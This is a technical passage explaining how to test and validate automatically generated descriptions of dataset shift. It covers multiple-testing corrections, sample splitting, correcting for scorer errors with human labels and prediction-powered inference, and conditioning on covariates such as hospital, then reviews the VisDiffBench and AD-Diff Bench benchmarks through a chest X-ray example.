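Something like this probably happened when Dunlap and colleagues compared ImageNetV2 with ImageNet. The highest-scoring description was "photos taken from Instagram". The researchers took it as a sign that ImageNetV2's photographs were more recent, and the metadata confirmed this, with 72% uploaded between 2012 and 2013 and the rest in the following year. However, the photographs had been uploaded to Flickr, so the description gives the wrong source if taken literally. The encoder had most likely responded to a style of photograph that was common on Instagram.

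### When one encoder does every step

A team might use CLIP embeddings to raise the alarm, select the examples and score the phrases. It is then tempting to treat a high score as confirmation of the alarm. The algebra shows why that is a mistake. Let all embeddings have length 1, and let $d=\mu_q-\mu_p$ be the average deployment embedding minus the average reference embedding. If the MMD uses the dot product as its similarity function, then, apart from small terms that compare an image with itself,

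$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\lVert d\rVert^2,\qquad w(t)=e_t\cdot d,\qquad s_y=e_y\cdot d.$$

The alarm depends on the length of $d$, the witness function selects films whose embeddings point along $d$, and the difference score is higher for phrases whose embeddings point along $d$. If the thin white line barely changes the film embeddings, it hardly affects $d$ and every step misses it, whereas a printed date that changes them a lot will influence every step. The algebra is less tidy with other similarity functions or the AUROC, but all the steps still depend on the same embeddings.

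Benchmarks can have this problem too. Truetsch and colleagues built one part of theirs by using a CLIP model to find the 100 images closest to a keyword and treating that keyword as the correct answer. A scorer of the same type will tend to rank the keyword highly. On this part, proposing candidates from images and then scoring them was 15 percentage points more accurate than the single-step VLM, compared with 9 points on images from a web search and 3 points on images selected by human annotations. The researchers attribute the pattern to the annotated sets being cleaner, which is plausible, but some of the 15 points may come from the overlap between selection and scoring.

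SigLIP is not a very independent check on CLIP, since both did badly on the same tests. A VLM that answers questions may also share some of their errors, because most such models contain a CLIP-like encoder, as Kang and colleagues point out. A better check uses information that didn't pass through the encoder. In the hospital example, the best would be a record of which machine took each film, if one exists.

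Simple image measurements can also score a candidate. VisDiff described pictures from version 2 of the image generator Stable Diffusion as having more "frames or borders" than pictures from version 1. Dunlap and colleagues used an ordinary edge-detection program to search for long, straight white lines and found them in 13.6% of version 2's pictures and 5.4% of version 1's. A similar program, adjusted for thinner lines, could check the hospital's films for signs of the damaged detector.

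An object detector can check descriptions that mention objects. VisDiff's descriptions suggested that two ImageNet classifiers made more errors on images with people. Dunlap and colleagues used a detector to find the images with people. One classifier's accuracy was 67.2% on those images and 70.0% on the rest, and the other's was 68.8% and 72.3%. This supports the part about people, but VisDiff's description was "people interacting with objects", and the detector didn't test for interaction.

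Detectors also make mistakes. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested three of them on composite pictures with a known number of objects. One detector, SAM 3, counted correctly in 90% of pictures with 12 objects and 83% of pictures with 30 when the objects had been chosen because SAM 3 could recognise them. Another, OWLv2, was correct in 69% and 40%. When the objects had not been chosen this way, SAM 3 detected none in 16% to 23% of the pictures. A team that wants to count breathing tubes should first test its detector on films that a person has labelled.

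A person can also check the description directly. If a radiographer labels 100 random films from each set without knowing which set each film comes from, about 35 deployment films and 10 reference films should be portable. That is enough to confirm the hospital's main shift. The white line is too rare for a random sample of this size, so the radiographer should instead review the top-ranked films, mixed with an equal number of reference films chosen in the same way.

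## Testing whether a description is more than chance

Scoring candidates on the full sets shrinks the differences that arise by chance but doesn't remove them, and the more candidates a team tests, the more chance differences it will find. Suppose none of thirty candidates describes a real change in the hospital's films. The team runs a t-test on each and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

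$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79.$$

Testing a longer list of concepts produces more false discoveries. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives the example of 10,000 named concepts, of which 100 really differ between two groups. Even if testing each concept at the 5% significance level finds all 100, it also wrongly flags about 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of the apparent discoveries are false.

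### Correcting for the number of candidates

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With thirty candidates, a description passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/30 ≈ 0.0017, which keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among those kept. To hold this rate at $\alpha$ with $M$ candidates, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ whose p-value is at most $r\alpha/M$, and keeps every candidate up to that rank. Suppose these are the six smallest of thirty p-values, with $\alpha$ at 10%:

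| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0150 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0200 |

Without a correction, all six descriptions pass. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the fourth, even though it misses its own limit, because the fifth passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlation between them.

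Zhong and colleagues used this procedure at 10% for D5 and kept 13 of the 21 differences that crowdworkers had checked. A Bonferroni correction at 5% would have required a p-value below 0.0024. It would have excluded the finding that "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" was true of Trump's immigration speeches more often than Obama's, because that finding had a p-value of 0.006.

The hospital's main shift passes any of these tests, since a rise from 10% to 35% in sets of 1,000 films is about 14 standard errors. The evidence is weaker for the white line, which appears on ten of the 1,000 deployment films and on no reference film. If the line had nothing to do with the date, the chance of all ten falling in the deployment set would be about 0.001. That is low enough to pass with a list of thirty candidates, but far above the Bonferroni limit of 0.000005 for 10,000 concepts. A short list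 therefore makes rare changes easier to detect, provided it includes the right candidate.

### Testing on data the proposer did not use

Correcting for thirty tests is valid only if the candidate descriptions don't depend on the films used to test them. Suppose the films have 1,000 properties, none of which really differs between the sets. The most extreme of them will typically have a p-value of about 0.001 by chance. If a classifier ranks the films by that property and the proposer describes it, the description passes the Bonferroni limit for thirty tests, even though it was in effect selected from 1,000 comparisons.

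Sample splitting solves this problem. The team selects examples and proposes candidates using one half of each set, then tests the candidates on the other half. A property that differed between the first halves by chance will pass an uncorrected test on the second halves only 5% of the time. The team still has to correct for testing thirty candidates.

D5 splits its data this way, but only its human evaluation uses the held-out half. The system's own t-test, with a cut-off of 0.001, runs on the same half that supplies the proposer's examples. With 60 candidates, that cut-off would let through only 0.06 false ones on average if the candidates had nothing to do with the data. This is strict, but it doesn't replace testing on new texts.

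Splitting the films makes the test less sensitive. With 500 films per set, the white line would appear on about five deployment films, and the p-value would rise to about 0.03, which is too high to be significant when testing thirty candidates. The hospital could instead propose candidates from this month's films and test them on next month's, against reference films it had set aside.

### Repeated films and very large samples

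An ordinary t-test treats every film as independent, which is often false because patients in intensive care may have an X-ray every day. Suppose a pacemaker is visible on 60 of 1,000 deployment films and 30 of 1,000 reference films. The p-value is about 0.001. But if the extra 30 films come from two patients who stayed for weeks, the evidence is only two patients with pacemakers, which could easily be chance. Driving data has the same problem when many frames come from one drive past the same parked van.

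A cluster bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole patients. The team draws patients at random with replacement, takes all the films of each patient drawn, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method to comments on scientific papers, resampling 82 papers 10,000 times instead of treating comments on the same paper as independent. Sample splitting must also keep all of a patient's films in the same half.

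Very large samples have the opposite problem, because real but trivial differences pass the test. With 100,000 independent films in each set, a rise from 30% to 31% has a p-value of about 0.000001. The team can guard against this by choosing the smallest gap worth reporting before looking at the results, and keeping a candidate only if its whole confidence interval lies above that gap. For portable films, assuming independence and a perfect scorer, the interval is 25 ± 3.5 percentage points, which is well above a minimum of 5 points.

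### How scorer errors shrink or create a gap

The tests so far take the scorer's answers as correct. For a yes/no scorer, let sensitivity $q_1$ be the share of films with the property that it flags, and specificity $q_0$ the share of films without the property that it leaves unflagged. If the true share is $\theta$, the scorer flags a share

$$p=\theta\,q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

a standard relationship that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as graders. Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives

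$$p=(1-q_0)+\theta\,(q_1+q_0-1).$$

If both error rates are the same in the two sets, the term $1-q_0$ cancels when we subtract one set's observed rate from the other's, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $q_0+q_1-1$. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 14. Equal error rates can therefore hide a small difference, but they can't create a gap when the true gap is zero.

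If the scorer's error rates differ between the two sets, it can show a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 10% of the films in both sets show a breathing tube and the scorer's sensitivity is 0.8 on both. Its specificity is 0.95 on the reference films but only 0.85 on the deployment films, perhaps because it mistakes the wires on portable films for tubes. On average, it will then report tubes in 12.5% of the reference films and 21.5% of the deployment films.

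| Share of all films | Reference | Deployment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube present | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Tube present and flagged | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| No tube but flagged | 4.5% | 13.5% | 9 |
| All flagged | 12.5% | 21.5% | 9 |

With 1,000 films in each set, this false gap of 9 points is more than five standard errors from zero. It would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for even 10,000 concepts, and it would reappear in a held-out half because the scorer makes the same mistakes there. Adding films would only make the gap look more certain. Unequal error rates are a serious possibility because the scorer is itself a model, and the team is using it because the data have changed.

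D5's results show that a scorer's p-values can be misleading. For "mentions lack of legroom", the p-value was about $10^{-45}$ with the model's answers and 0.001 with crowdworkers' answers on fewer than 200 texts. Much of that difference comes from the sample size, but the measured gap between the two sets of texts also fell, from 0.38 to 0.16. If the model had the same error rates in both sets, its gap would have been smaller than the human one. It may have erred more in one set than in the other, or selecting candidates with high model scores may have favoured overestimates. Across the 13 confirmed differences, the model's gaps and the human ones had a rank correlation of 71%, which Zhong and colleagues call informative yet unreliable.

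False positives matter most for rare properties. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that the relative bias from false positives grows in proportion to the false positive rate divided by the true share. Suppose white lines appear in 1% of deployment films and no reference films, and a scorer detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other films. It then flags about 2.9% of deployment films and 2% of reference films. With 1,000 films per set, that gap is well within chance, so the comparison would miss the white line even though the scorer is about 98% accurate.

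### Correcting with a small human-labelled sample

If the team knows the scorer's error rates, it can solve the equation above for the true share:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model graders and estimating both rates from human labels.

The hospital would need labels from both sets. If it measured the grader's sensitivity and specificity only on reference films, it would get 0.8 and 0.95, and the corrected deployment share in the breathing-tube example would be (0.215 − 0.05)/0.75 = 22%. The corrected reference share would be 10%, so the false gap would grow from 9 points to 12. With the deployment specificity of 0.85, the corrected deployment share is (0.215 − 0.15)/0.65 = 10%, and the gap disappears. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge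 Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that reusing one set of labels requires the grader's error rates to stay the same. The labelled films should also be a random sample of each set, since error rates among the top-ranked films may be quite different.

The estimator becomes unstable when $q_0+q_1-1$ is small. When it is 0.1, an error of one point in $p$ becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. The estimator also fails if the scorer flags nothing, because the numerator is then zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with an automated agent in which a language-model judge flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction recovered none of them.

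Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly. Suppose that people label $n$ randomly chosen films from one set, with $Y_i$ equal to 1 if film $i$ has the property and 0 if not. The scorer's answer is $f(x_i)$, and it also scores $N$ other films $\tilde x_j$ from the same set. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta^{\text{PP}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-Y_i\big).$$

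The first term is the scorer's average on the unlabelled films, and the second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is its average error on the labelled ones. Suppose a radiographer labels 200 films from each of the hospital's sets. Among the 200 deployment films, the scorer flags 43 and the radiographer finds tubes in 20, so the rectifier is 23/200 = 11.5 points and the estimate is 21.5 − 11.5 = 10%. Among the 200 reference films, the scorer flags 25 and the radiographer finds tubes in 20, so the rectifier is 5/200 = 2.5 points and the estimate is 12.5 − 2.5 = 10%. The correction removes the false gap between the sets, and the team doesn't have to calculate sensitivity or specificity.

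The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta^{\text{PP}}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the scorer's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ that of its answers. The interval is valid for any scorer, however bad, if the films are independent and the samples are reasonably large, but a bad scorer makes it wide. For the portable films, a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 would give about ±4.1 points from 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled deployment films, compared with ±6.6 from the labels alone. For the breathing tubes, the poor scorer gives ±5.9 points, which is worse than the ±4.2 from simply ignoring it.

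*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the scorer receives. With $\bar Y$ for the average human label, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ for the scorer's averages on the unlabelled and labelled films, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n).$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda=0$ uses only the labels. For the breathing tubes, the best weight is about 0.28, which narrows the interval to about ±3.8 points. That's hardly narrower than the interval from the labels alone, so the hospital might do better to improve the scorer first. If the hospital uses the labelled films to do this, for example by rewriting the question, it needs fresh labels for the correction.

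The number of human labels also limits how small a gap the team can detect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing that number and warns that counting a model's predictions as true labels makes a study look more sensitive than it is.

### Testing thousands of named concepts

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when many candidates overlap. A sparse autoencoder may have several features for breathing tubes, and testing them all carries little more risk of a false positive than testing one. Carlson developed a method for this case. It uses an autoencoder trained on other data to record which of several thousand concepts are active in each text, so the list of concepts doesn't depend on the texts under test. It then tests every concept for a difference between two groups.

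The method allows a few false discoveries. The user picks a small number $k$, and the method keeps the chance of $k$ or more false discoveries at or below 5%. It estimates the threshold from the data:

1. For each text and concept, it calculates how far the text is from the average.
2. It multiplies all of a text's deviations by one random number, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero.
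3. It adds up the results for each concept and records the $k$-th largest total.
4. It repeats this with new random numbers and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the recorded totals fall below.

All the concepts in a text share one random number, so overlapping concepts rise and fall together, as they do in the real data. Further rounds can lower the threshold for the remaining concepts.

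Carlson reanalysed four economics experiments, in which the groups differed in what participants had read or been told, or in whether they could use ChatGPT:

| Texts | Number of texts | Concepts | Discoveries, $k=1$ | Discoveries, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation after reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
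| Guesses at why someone joined a political campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Work emails written with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, Bonferroni would have found 97 differences, so most of the gain came from accepting up to four false discoveries rather than from the better threshold. In the second, the three discoveries at $k=1$ included "the word 'a/an' before 'result'", which is of little use. The 17 at $k=5$ included supply, demand and labour shortages, and at least 13 of them should be real. The counts also include near-duplicates, such as three concepts for the emails that all responded to "I hope this email finds you well".

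The guarantee holds for large samples of independent texts, so it's least certain for the 138 emails. Carlson suggests checking the guarantee with randomly assigned placebo groups, where every discovery must be false. A hospital could check its pipeline the same way by shuffling patients between the reference and deployment sets, running every step from selection to testing, and counting the descriptions that pass.

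A significant concept still needs a correct description. Carlson has one language model describe the concept and another use the description to predict whether the concept is active in held-out texts. Carlson counts a description as good if its accuracy is above 0.75, which is a weak standard for rare concepts. If a concept is active in 10% of texts, a description that matches no texts would be 90% accurate. Carlson also defines precision and recall, which would reveal this failure, but reports accuracy.

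*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different correction, called knockoffs. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, with similar correlations but no real link to the outcome, and keeps the features that clearly outperform their copies. Unlike Carlson's method, knockoffs require a good model of how thousands of features vary together.

### When the mix of hospitals has already changed

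A description can pass all these tests and still contain only what the team already knew. Suppose the classifier serves two hospitals. Hospital A supplied 80% of the reference films and supplies 50% of the deployment films. The rest of both sets comes from hospital B, which prints a logo on every film. The table gives each property's share in the reference set and then in the deployment set.

| Property | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
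|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 20% → 50% |
| Portable scan | 10% → 10% | 10% → 20% | 10% → 15% |
| Blurred | 10% → 20% | 30% → 8% | 14% → 14% |

Ranking by the overall gap puts the logo first, although nothing about it changed at either hospital. The doubling of portable scans at B comes a distant second, and the two changes in blurring cancel out completely. Writing $c$ for the hospital and $h$ for the property, the overall gap has two parts:

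$$q(h)-p(h)=\sum_c\big[q(c)-p(c)\big]\,p(h\mid c)+\sum_c q(c)\,\big[q(h\mid c)-p(h\mid c)\big].$$

The first sum comes from the mix of hospitals and the second from changes within them. The two sums are 30 and 0 points for the logo; 0 and 5 for portable scans; and 6 and −6 for blurring. If the team already knows about the mix, it needs a description of the changes within hospitals.

The alarm can also adjust for context, using the tests in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022), which detect only changes that a chosen variable, such as the hospital, doesn't explain. The search for a description should adjust for the same variable as the alarm. Otherwise, a change in the mix of hospitals could set off an alarm that doesn't adjust for hospital, and a search within hospitals would find nothing to explain it.

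Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, build this conditioning into the choice of sparse autoencoder features. Their starting point is the lasso, a regression that predicts which group a text belongs to while setting most features' weights to zero. They adapt it in two ways:

- **Demeaning and reweighting** subtracts each stratum's average from both the features and the group labels, where a stratum would be a hospital in this example. It then gives small strata more weight, so that large ones don't dominate. At hospital B every film has the logo, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the logo drops out.
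- **Interaction terms** add the product of each feature and the covariate, so a feature can have different effects in different strata. This is necessary for blurring, which rose at A and fell at B.

Xu and colleagues tested both on summaries of bills from the US Congress. In one test, the topics of interest made up only 20% of one group. In the other, the difference between the groups reversed after 2011. A language model scored how well the generated descriptions matched the true differences, from 0 to 1. The last column gives a reference point, where a language model received examples directly from the two sides of each true difference.

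| Test | Ordinary lasso | Demeaned and reweighted | Interaction terms | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of interest rare | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Difference reverses | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Each method helped only with the problem it was designed for, so a team has to guess which problem it has or run both methods. Interaction terms should in theory cover both problems, but they multiply the number of features, and most of the new features are nearly always zero when a stratum is rare. Simply giving a language model the texts with their covariate labels scored only 0.06 in the first test and 0.22 in the second.

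The evidence from real data is limited. Experts rated descriptions of congressional speeches and of mathematics lessons for helpfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5. Descriptions found only by the demeaned and reweighted method averaged 3.10, compared with 2.50 for those found only by the ordinary lasso. These averages cover just five descriptions per method, with two experts for each dataset.

Xu and colleagues warn that their methods can't identify which covariates matter or correct for ones the researcher leaves out, and that dividing the data too finely leaves too few texts in each stratum. Conditioning on too much is also risky. If the hospital with the new intensive care ward conditioned on the ward, the rise in portable films could disappear from the results, because it may come entirely from the ward. The team would also have to examine the new ward's films separately, because it has no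 reference films to compare them with.

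## How often the descriptions are right

To measure how often a system describes the real change, researchers build pairs of image sets with a known difference, run the system on each pair, and grade its descriptions against that difference. A significance test can't measure this because it only tests whether a given description fits more of the deployment images than of the reference images.

### VisDiffBench, the 2023 baseline

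Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, a set of 187 pairs of image sets, to test VisDiff. In 37 pairs, one set contains ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other shows similar objects in a different style or setting, such as in sketches or at night. For the other 150, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers downloaded the top 100 Bing image results for each sentence. One easy pair compares dogs playing in a park with cats playing in a park, a medium one compares SUVs with sedans on a road, and a hard one compares people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there.

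GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving 1 for a full match with the known difference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The top-1 score is the average grade of a system's first answer, and the top-5 score is the average of the best grade among its first five. The table gives both scores as percentages for the proposers and scorers described in earlier sections.

| Proposer | Scorer | Changed style or setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
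|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted embeddings | CLIP similarity | 68 / 85 | 48 / 69 | 13 / 33 | 12 / 23 |
| Grid of images, LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP similarity | 27 / 39 | 71 / 81 | 39 / 49 | 28 / 43 |
| Grid of images, GPT-4V | CLIP similarity | 86 / 92 | 95 / 100 | 75 / 87 | 57 / 74 |
| Captions, GPT-4 | Questions about captions | 42 / 70 | 60 / 92 | 49 / 77 | 31 / 61 |
| Captions, GPT-4 | Questions about images | 78 / 88 | 78 / 99 | 58 / 80 | 38 / 62 |
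| Captions, GPT-4 | CLIP similarity | 78 / 96 | 88 / 99 | 75 / 86 | 61 / 80 |

The last row is VisDiff, which scored 61% on the hard pairs with its first answer and 80% with its best of five. All three caption rows use the same proposer, so the drop from 61% to 38% or 31% is due to the scorer alone. Whether captions or GPT-4V work better is much less clear. GPT-4V did better on the easy pairs and scored four points lower on the hard ones, a difference of two pairs out of fifty. In a separate experiment, VisDiff scored 63% on the same hard pairs.

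These figures are best treated as a baseline, since newer models have replaced every model in the table. Riccio and colleagues later gave the proposer graphs, which did better than VisDiff's captions in five of six comparisons.

People don't always find the official answer either. Three annotators each listed up to five differences (usually one or two) between each pair of sets, then read the official answer. On average, they accepted it as correct 96% of the time and as the best description 93% of the time, but it matched something they had written only 76% of the time. VisDiff's averages over all 187 pairs work out to about 75% for its first answer and 90% for the best of five. That is roughly human performance, although the comparison is loose because the annotators judged their own matches and VisDiff could earn half credit.

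Some of the hard pairs also differ in ways that barely show in a photograph. Examples are free-verse poems versus sonnets, orchestras playing Baroque versus Classical music, and diesel versus electric trucks. A low score on such pairs is weak evidence about how well a system describes visible changes.

A bigger problem for monitoring is that the benchmark has no differences in position, size or image quality, as Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge. Most of its differences concern objects, styles and actions. A damaged X-ray detector changes image quality, so we can't use VisDiff's 61% to estimate how often it would describe the hospital's white line, even if the line were on every film.

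### Driving images and object patches

Truetsch and colleagues published a second benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, in September 2026. It has 320 pairs of sets, all showing things that a car might meet on the road, and the researchers collected them in three ways:

- **Web search:** 180 pairs, collected from Bing much as in VisDiffBench. The researchers removed pairs that didn't show the intended difference or that prominently showed another one.
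- **Human annotations:** 60 pairs cut from three collections of driving data (KITTI, nuImages and Waymo), using labels that people had already attached to each object. The sets range from 10 to 8,000 images.
- **CLIP search:** 80 pairs from the same driving data. One set contains the 100 images closest to a keyword, and the other contains 100 random images of the same type of object.

Each image is a patch showing one object, not a whole street scene. A street scene may contain dozens of people and vehicles, so comparing whole scenes easily misses a change in one of them. It also tends to produce descriptions such as "3 more people with red shirts", which are hard to combine across thousands of images.

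To make a patch, the system takes an object's bounding box from existing labels or from a detector. If a camera recorded the object many times, the system keeps only one image. It then enlarges the box by 50% to include some surroundings, cuts out that area, and draws a red frame around the object so that the VLM can identify it in a crowd. The user then sorts the patches into two sets, for example by city, and runs the usual pipeline on them.

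Patches make it possible to compare pedestrians only with pedestrians and trace a description back to particular people or vehicles. But they leave out most of what is outside the boxes. A change in road markings or weather would show only at the edges of the patches, and an object the detector missed would not be compared at all.

All the proposers used the same open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which a hospital with private data could run on its own computers. The table gives top-1 and top-5 scores as percentages, averaged over three runs.

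| Method | Web search | Human annotations | CLIP search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, then separate scoring | 73 / 88 | 56 / 78 | 64 / 80 |
| Captions, then separate scoring | 70 / 83 | 60 / 83 | 63 / 81 |
| Subtracted embeddings, then separate scoring | 33 / 45 | 20 / 28 | 41 / 55 |
| Images, with proposing and ranking in one step | 64 / 85 | 53 / 70 | 49 / 62 |

Captions no longer have a clear advantage over images. They are three points behind on the web images, four ahead on the annotated ones and about level on the rest. Truetsch and colleagues attribute this to better VLMs, since Qwen3-VL accepts forty separate images instead of needing a grid. Using one model throughout also made the comparison fairer. In 2023, captions went to GPT-4 while one of the two image grids went to the much weaker LLaVA-1.5, so part of the captions' lead over that grid probably came from the stronger model.

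Other evidence supports the explanation about grids. In *VLM-SubtleBench*, Kim, Lee and Park (2026) asked a version of GPT-5 about differences between two similar images. When they joined the two images into one picture, the model's average accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.2%, and accuracy dropped in nine of the ten categories.

If captions and images give equal accuracy, using the images directly is simpler because it skips the captioning step. The single-step method is even faster, by orders of magnitude on large datasets, and its top-5 score on web images is close to the best. It could be useful for quick guesses that a separate scorer then checks.

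The annotated pairs were the hardest for most methods, even though their sets are the cleanest. Patches from driving cameras are often small, blurred or dark, and people also find some of the annotated distinctions difficult, such as telling a parked car from a stopped car with a driver inside. On the web images, the image method's top-1 score fell from 84% on easy pairs to 59% on hard ones.

That 59% can't be compared directly with VisDiff's 61%, because the two benchmarks use different images, judges and definitions of "hard". The two tables therefore don't show how much the newer models have improved the descriptions.

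### What the judges' grades mean

Both benchmarks use a language model as judge because simpler ways of comparing texts work badly. For example, "equestrian race" and "people riding racing horses" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no words. Dunlap and colleagues had four people grade 200 descriptions and compared their average grades with several automatic scores. The correlation with the human grades was 0.80 for GPT-4, 0.62 for GPT-3.5, and 0.14 for BLEU-4, a common measure of overlapping word sequences.

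A correlation of 0.80 is good, but it doesn't show that the scores are at the right level. If a judge gave every mediocre answer half a point too much, its grades could still rise and fall with the human grades, but the benchmark's percentages would be too high.

Truetsch and colleagues instead reported how closely their judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, agreed with a human annotator. The two gave the same grade for 80.3% of more than 1,000 descriptions, and their grades differed by 0.104 on average. If every disagreement had been half a point, the average difference would have been 0.197 × 0.5 = 0.0985, so the grades must have been half a point apart on about 19% of the descriptions and a full point apart on about 1%.

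The judge therefore almost never scored a wrong answer as perfect or a perfect answer as wrong. Nearly all its disagreements with the annotator involved partial matches. But this check used descriptions from VisDiffBench, and the judge may be more or less accurate on descriptions of traffic.

Partial credit makes the scores harder to interpret. Let $f_1$ be the share of answers that match fully and $f_{1/2}$ the share that match partially. The average grade is

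$$a=f_1+\tfrac12 f_{1/2}.$$

Since the shares of full and partial matches can't add up to more than 1, the share of full matches must lie between $2a-1$ and $a$. For VisDiff's score of 61% on the hard pairs, that range is 22% to 61%. The same score could therefore come from a system that is right 61% of the time and useless otherwise, or from one that is right 22% of the time and partly right otherwise.

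A description can count as a partial match if it is too broad or too narrow. If one set shows dogs in the snow and the other shows dogs next to cats, GPT-4 is instructed to give half credit to both "animals in the snow" and "golden retrievers on a ski slope". For the hospital's white line, "image artefacts" and "white line on films of elderly women" would also each get half credit. The first is too broad but would still lead someone to check the machines, while the second is too narrow and could lead the team to look for a cause in those patients.

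Judges can be too strict or too lenient. When VisDiff compared baskets of green apples with baskets of red ones, it answered "green apples", and GPT-4 gave this only half credit. Lenient mistakes matter more for top-5 scores, because one generous grade out of five is enough to raise the score. If each wrong answer had an independent 5% chance of getting credit, a system with five wrong answers would get some credit in $1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$ of cases.

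The judge compares texts without examining the images, so it can also reject a true description. If the hospital's films were a benchmark pair with "portable chest X-ray" as the answer, "breathing tube" would probably score zero, even though tubes are more common in the deployment set. In this respect, the benchmarks understate how often the descriptions are true.

### Mixed and diluted sets

In both benchmarks, nearly every image in a set is supposed to show that set's property. Real shifts are rarely that consistent, so the researchers simulated less consistent ones with two settings, purity and concentration.

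Lowering the purity means swapping images between the two sets. At a purity of $r$, a share $(1-r)/2$ of each set has been swapped. At a purity of 0.4, for example, a set of cats contains 30% dogs and the set of dogs contains 30% cats. No images are swapped at a purity of 1, while at 0 half of each set is swapped, which makes the sets statistically identical.

Lowering the concentration means adding images from a third set to both sides. If an original set has $n_S$ images and the researchers add $n_D$ others, the concentration is

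$$c=\frac{n_S}{n_S+n_D}.$$

Diluting 100 images to a concentration of 0.01 means adding 9,900 more. The images that show the difference are all still there, but they are much harder to find.

The next table shows both settings on the same scale as the hospital's shifts. The last column gives the AUROC the correct description would have if a yes/no scorer made no mistakes.

| Case | Share in the first set | Share in the second set | AUROC |
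|---|---|---|---|
| Purity 0.4 | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Concentration 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Hospital, portable films | 35% | 10% | 0.625 |
| Hospital, white line | 1% | 0% | 0.505 |

VisDiff tolerated moderate mixing, with its top-1 score on the hard pairs falling from 63% at full purity to 49% at a purity of 0.4. Truetsch and colleagues tested both purity and concentration using 39 of their annotated pairs. Scores stayed fairly stable down to a purity or concentration of about 0.5 and then fell quickly, and no method was reliable at very low concentrations. The single-step method lost accuracy soonest as the concentration fell, probably because it ranks descriptions using only 100 images per set.

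The hospital's portable films fall outside the stable range, because their gap of 25 percentage points corresponds to a purity of 0.25, well below 0.5. They may still be easier to describe than the average benchmark pair, since a bedside film looks quite different from a standing one. But a shift of this size is unlikely to give the accuracy reported in the main results tables, and many real shifts are smaller.

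The white line shows why accuracy falls so far. The first difficulty is for the proposer. With three rounds of twenty random films, it has a 45% chance of receiving even one film with the line. The second is for the scorer, because a correct description has an AUROC of only 0.505:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.01\times1+0.99\times\tfrac12=0.505.$$

A lined film beats every reference film, but the other 99% of deployment films win only half of their comparisons. When a phrase has nothing to do with the shift, its AUROC varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard error of about

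$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}},$$

which is 0.013 for two sets of 1,000 films. Such a phrase therefore has about a 35% chance of scoring above 0.505. If the other 29 candidates are all irrelevant and independent of one another, about ten of them will rank above the correct description.

With 100,000 films in each set, the standard error falls to 0.0013 and chance is no longer the main problem. But the white line would still rank below any common property whose frequency differed slightly between the sets. If the share of films showing a pacemaker rose from 3% to 5%, "pacemaker" would have an AUROC of 0.51 and rank first. The AUROC measures how well a phrase separates the sets, which has little to do with how urgently someone should act on the difference.

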